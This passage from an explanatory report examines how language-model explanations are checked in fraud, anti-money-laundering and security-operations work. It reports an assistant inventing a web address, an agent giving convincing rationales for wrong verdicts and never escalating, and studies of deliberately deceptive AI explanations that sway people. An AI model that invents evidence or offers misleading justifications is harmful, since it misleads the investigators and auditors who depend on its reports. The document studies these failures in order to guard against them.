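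Seeding known errors is more useful for measuring over-reliance than for reducing it. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) proposes planting mistakes in work that someone has already verified, then counting how many the reviewers catch. A bank could mix in closed cases where the model's score was badly wrong, show the SHAP list for half of them, and compare how often analysts followed the score. Planting errors is worthwhile because ratings alone can mislead. Without the six problems that Kaur and colleagues planted, the data scientists' ratings would have suggested that they understood the charts well.

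The paper also notes the main limitation, that seeded errors test analysts only on the kinds of mistake someone thought to plant. An analyst who learns to spot misleading scores caused by missing birth dates may still miss a new kind of fraud. The number of seeded errors also needs to be fairly large, because if analysts catch 30 of 50, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way.

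A bank can track confidence against accuracy by using the three-level scale from the April 2026 experiment and comparing how often analysts are right at each level, with and without explanations. If explanations help, strongly confident decisions should become more common without becoming less accurate. In the second-review example, the accuracy of strongly confident decisions fell from 90% to 86%. A bank would need several hundred such decisions in each condition to detect this drop. Past payments with known outcomes would suit this test better than live ones.

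## What changes when a language model writes the explanation?

Anyone with the fraud model, the alert and the background cases can check a list of SHAP values by recomputing it. A language model's paragraph is harder to check because it may mix numbers from the fraud model with facts from the customer's records and a judgment the language model has added. The job the team has given the language model determines what the text should be faithful to.

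### Rewording, investigating and deciding

The simplest job for a language model is to reword the SHAP values. For the earlier payment, these were 0.35 for a new device, 0.20 for a new country and 0.10 for a high amount. "The device and country are both new, and the amount is high" is faithful to those values, but "A thief is using the account abroad" adds a cause that they don't contain. Herrewijnen and colleagues relay a warning that language models can over-interpret such numbers, leave some out or invent causes. They recommend a fixed format and a verification step. Software can do much of the verification by comparing the features, signs and order in the text with the original list, but any fault in the list will still carry over into the text.

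A language model can also gather evidence about an alert that a fraud model has scored. Its report should then be faithful to the records it cites. It can fail by inventing a record, misreading one or leaving out an important one. Even an accurate report may not explain why the fraud model gave the alert a high score.

When the language model decides the case itself, its justification should be faithful to its own reasoning, which is much harder to check. Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that a language model generates its explanation by the same process as its answer, without access to what produced the answer. Asking for an explanation can also change the answer. Deletion tests are less reliable here than for a fraud model, because the same prompt can give different answers on different runs, and removing a comma can change the result. A language model may even keep classifying the mood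 of a text after researchers have removed every word that expressed a mood.

| Job | What the text should match | Typical failure | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording SHAP values | The attribution | Adds a cause or drops a feature | Compare the text with the numbers |
| Gathering evidence | The records | Invents, misreads or omits a record | Open the records and repeat the searches |
| Deciding and justifying | The language model's own reasoning | Gives a reason that did not affect the decision | Change the facts behind the reason and run it again, several times |

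### A money-laundering system that must cite its evidence

*Explainable AML Triage with LLMs*, published in April 2026, describes a system that gathers evidence and recommends a decision. An alert might concern, for example, an account that received nine transfers of just under $10,000 in a week.

The system first retrieves evidence from the bank's policies, descriptions of known laundering patterns, the customer's profile, the rule or score that triggered the alert, the transactions and similar past cases. Every item has an identifier and a date. The software filters the items by customer, period and access rights, ranks the rest by relevance, and takes a fixed number of each type so that one type can't crowd out the others.

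The language model then fills in a structured record. It recommends dismissing, monitoring or escalating the alert, states its confidence, and writes a rationale with at least one citation in every paragraph. It must list supporting evidence separately from contradicting or missing evidence. The nine transfers would be listed as supporting evidence, while the other list would include the customer's cash-heavy restaurant and the lack of sales records to account for the money.

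Next, a verifier checks that every cited item exists and that the draft's amounts, dates and thresholds match it. If the verifier finds an error, such as a total that conflicts with the cited record, it reports the specific problem and the language model writes a new draft.

Finally, the system runs two kinds of counterfactual checks. The first changes a fact, for example by reducing the nine transfers to two. A separate set of rules or a small scoring model determines whether that should change the outcome, and the language model has to revise its reasons to match. The second removes a key piece of evidence, such as the transfer records. If the system still recommends escalation for the same reason, its recommendation didn't depend on the records it cited.

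| Measure | What it counts | Language model alone | With retrieval | With retrieval and counterfactual checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citation validity | Cited items that exist in the evidence supplied | 0.62 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Evidence support | Sentences whose cited items contain the names and numbers mentioned | 0.54 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| Counterfactual faithfulness | Removals of key evidence after which the citations and the reasons or decision changed as expected | 0.39 | 0.57 | 0.76 |
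| Invented policy | Claims about bank policy that its policies don't contain | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

Citation validity, which the verifier is there to enforce, is the least demanding measure. It shows only that a cited item exists, not that it supports the claim. Evidence support is stricter, but a sentence can pass by repeating the right figures. For example, "The nine transfers show that the customer is laundering drug money" would pass if the cited record listed nine transfers. An evidence-support rate of 0.88 also leaves many reports with at least one unsupported sentence. If such errors were independent, only about 28% of ten-sentence reports would have none.

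Counterfactual faithfulness comes closest to testing whether the stated reasons affected the decision. The full system scored 0.76, failing about a quarter of these tests. That score may be too high, because the verifier already blocks citations of removed items, which makes part of the test almost automatic. The paper also refers to a section on the test procedure that it doesn't contain, so it's unclear how the researchers chose the key item or decided what change to expect. The test can also understate faithfulness. If two records both show that an account belongs to a known money mule, removing either one may change nothing, even though the system used both.

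All these figures rest on synthetic data. The main dataset has 20,000 alerts and over 16 million transactions, generated by a statistical model fitted to a Danish bank's confidential records. A simulator supplied further cases, and software wrote the summaries of past cases from the transaction data. The paper doesn't name the language models, and no investigators took part. On these alerts, the full system escalated 75% of the suspicious cases, and 53% of its escalations were correct. A graph-based model that gave no written reasons escalated 71% of the suspicious cases, and 46% of its escalations were correct. The results suggest that required citations and checks reduce invented facts, but they can't show whether an investigator with a real customer's incomplete records would decide better.

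### An AI companion in a working security team

*It is Not Yet Another Tool*, published in September 2026, describes a 14-month field study at a university's security operations centre, during which two doctoral students worked as analysts and built an assistant called the Companion. Given an alert, a language model searches logs, device records and threat databases, then drafts the report that an analyst would otherwise write. It has read-only access to the data, and an analyst closes the ticket. The published analysis covers about three months and 108 tickets on which six analysts chose to use the Companion. Three of them handled 100 of the tickets.

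The analysts used at least part of the draft's text on 91% of the tickets, but agreed with its verdict on only 67% and kept its recommendation on 69%. They evidently valued the draft's evidence more than its judgment. Of the 40 alerts that the Companion called uncertain, analysts closed 26 as harmless. Fifteen of those involved the same tunnelling service, which looks suspicious in a single alert. None of the Companion's tools could show that the service is ordinary on a network where students run their own devices.

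At first, the Companion reported its search results as text, and analysts were reluctant to rely on them; one insisted on repeating every search by hand. The researchers then made the software take a screenshot of each source page, which the language model could not invent as it could a sentence about a search result. Analysts had used the Companion on three tickets in the four weeks before this change. In the last four weeks of the study, they used it on 48% of all tickets. Familiarity and a later redesign of the report probably explain some of the growth, but analysts kept at least some of the screenshots on 90% of the tickets after the change.

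The drafts contained errors. One named a suspicious web address that was neither in the alert nor in any search result, and nothing in the text set it apart from a real finding. The analyst discovered the error by asking where the address had come from. Another draft reported malware on a computer because the alert's background notes linked to a sample of that malware. The analyst closed that ticket as harmless. Nobody independently reinvestigated the tickets, so the study can't show how many errors the analysts missed.

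One analyst, asked what would make the Companion easier to trust, said they "would need to see the pathway" to its conclusion. The interface shows each search, its raw result and the language model's reasoning steps. The searches and results record what the software did, but the reasoning steps are text generated by the language model and may leave out whatever determined the verdict. An analyst can therefore reliably follow the pathway as far as the last search result, but not from there to a verdict of "malicious".

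On 26 tickets, analysts deleted the Companion's statement of uncertainty from the draft before filing the final report. They may have had good reason, as with the tunnelling service, but an auditor who reads the file later won't see the doubt or what settled it. The three main users thought the Companion saved them time. The researchers put the saving at 30% to 50%, based on the analysts' own estimates of how long the work took without it.

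### When an agent overrules the fraud model

A language model given SHAP values may not use them well. In *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection*, Sharma (2026) tested an agent (a language model that can call software tools) on 60 synthetic payments that a fraud model had given middling scores. Half were fraudulent. The agent could look up each payment, its score and the five largest SHAP values, the accounts' connections to others, and the most similar known frauds and honest payments. It then gave a verdict and a written rationale.

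The agent was right on 39 payments, or 65.0%. A rule that treated every score of at least 0.5 as fraud was right on 43, or 71.7%. The two disagreed on eight payments, and the agent was wrong on six of them. Eight disagreements are too few to show that the agent was worse, since a split at least that uneven would occur 29% of the time by chance. But the agent's rationale often read just as coherently when the agent had replaced a right decision with a wrong one, so it gave no warning of the error.

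One fraudulent payment had a score of 0.677, and its two largest SHAP values both pointed towards fraud. In its rationale, the agent called the score "the strongest piece of evidence" and mentioned that nine accounts had sent money to the recipient. It still concluded that the payment was honest, because the nearest honest example was closer than the nearest fraud. The agent used the same argument in all eight disagreements. A reviewer could confirm every fact in the rationale and still be misled by the weight the agent gave to one of them. The agent could also have escalated cases to a person, but it never did.

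Security agents can fail while they are still collecting evidence. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) compared five common ways of organising an agent on 1,247 alerts, of which 225 came from attacks. Every version missed at least 40.4% of the attacks. The simplest version, which made a few searches and then gave a verdict, missed the fewest.

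The agents tended to treat an empty search as a reason to dismiss the alert. One version dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches found no records, compared with 30.3% when at least one search found something. Some attacks may have left fewer traces, which would explain part of the gap. But an empty result may also mean the agent searched the wrong hour or machine, and a report of "no related activity found" would be literally true either way.

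Asking an agent to review its own verdicts made them less accurate overall. One version corrected 16 wrong verdicts but made 79 right ones wrong, and another corrected 25 but made 132 wrong. In the first version, most reversals involved no new evidence, so the agent had only reinterpreted the evidence it already had.

All five versions used GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, and current models would probably miss fewer attacks. The system's organisation also affected the results. Tsegai and colleagues built a system in which one agent proposes a verdict, another challenges it without seeing the first agent's reasoning, and a separate judge requires stronger evidence to dismiss an alert. With the same model, it missed only 3.1% of the attacks and sent 18.4% of alerts to analysts, close to the 18.0% that were real attacks. They designed it around failures on these same alerts, so a different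 set of attacks would be a stricter test.

### Convincing explanations of wrong answers

*Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) reports an early large experiment on persuasion that used GPT-3, now several generations old. In the experiment, 1,192 people rated the truth of 20 news headlines or trivia statements. They then saw an AI's verdict, with or without an explanation, and could revise their ratings. About half the verdicts were deliberately false. False verdicts changed people's beliefs more when they came with explanations, and deceptive explanations were more persuasive than honest ones. Explanations were less convincing when their reasons did not logically support the verdict.

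One of the paper's examples labels the statement that an aeroplane's black box is black as true and an explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive, although flight recorders are orange. One mislabelled item wouldn't overturn the result, but it calls for some caution because it would make "deceptive" explanations look more persuasive than they are.

In July 2026, Herrewijnen and colleagues wrote that people often find a language model's explanation of its own answer persuasive even when the answer is wrong. The two studies they cite tested something slightly different, because the researchers in both studies had arranged for the text to argue a particular side.

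In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write arguments for and against answers to 100 common-sense questions, then had people rate each answer's plausibility on a five-point scale. An argument in favour raised the ratings of wrong answers by almost half a point but lowered the ratings of right answers, perhaps because arguing for the obvious makes it seem doubtful. On questions about social situations, the gap between the ratings of right and wrong answers shrank from about 1.8 points to 1.0. The ratings without arguments came from an earlier study, so differences between the two groups of raters may have contributed to these changes.

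The other study, *When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026), gave more than 200 people explanations slanted to make wrong answers credible. Participants trusted these answers almost as much as correct ones with ordinary explanations. The slanted explanations worked best when they read like an expert's, with a neutral tone and citations or statistics.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) is a closer test of ordinary explanations. School leavers judged whether a language model had correctly answered hard science and mathematics problems that most of them could not solve. They were split into five groups of 25, and each person saw four right and four wrong answers.

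| What people saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Accepted answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that one-sided explanations and reasoning traces persuade people without informing them, but their table supports a milder claim. Only the one-sided explanations made people accept more wrong answers, and only by about 4 percentage points. The reasoning traces made people accept more right answers and did not change how often they accepted wrong ones. By the researchers' own measure, false trust was worst among people who saw no explanation. Each acceptance rate is based on about 100 judgments, so a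 difference between two groups has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

Showing arguments on both sides gave the best results, which is encouraging for systems that list contradicting evidence separately. But the advantage is small and could be due to chance, and Palta and colleagues found no such benefit. When their participants saw both arguments about a social situation, the gap between right and wrong answers was still only 1.0 points.

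In 83% of cases, participants said the one-sided argument helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, although a different language model had written the argument afterwards. They said the same in 56.5% of cases about the reasoning the AI had generated before answering.

Professional standards may also favour persuasive text. The checklist in *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!*, based partly on interviews with 15 security practitioners, begins with whether a report's main conclusion is clear and persuasive. This criterion is reasonable when a colleague has investigated, but a language model can write a persuasive conclusion whether or not the evidence supports it.

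### What citations leave unsolved

Citations that an investigator can open are a good defence against invented facts. The Companion's made-up web address had no source page, so requiring a screenshot with every address would have exposed it. Citations have to lead to the original record, because the language model's summary of a record can contain the same error as its report. Fan and colleagues found that citations helped wrong answers seem credible, so an investigator who sees references but doesn't open them can become more confident without gaining any evidence.

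A language model can still describe the facts accurately and reach the wrong verdict, as Sharma's agent did when it called a fraudulent payment legitimate. A team can make the verdict easier to question by showing the score and the original SHAP list beside the text, and by sending the case to a person when the agent's assessment differs strongly from the fraud model's. Sharma tried a similar rule, which sent two of the 60 payments to review. The agent had been wrong about both, but Sharma wrote the rule after seeing the results.

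Citations also can't reveal evidence that the agent never looked for. A report can accurately cite a search that found nothing because it covered the wrong hour or machine, so an investigator would need to see exactly what the search covered. A stricter system could require positive evidence of a harmless cause, such as a scheduled security scan, before dismissing an alert.

A correct citation also doesn't show that the cited fact affected the decision. The money-laundering system's removal tests measured that effect separately. As with SHAP lists, the difference between a correctly cited fact and one that affected the decision matters more for an audit file than for an investigator who only wants a lead.
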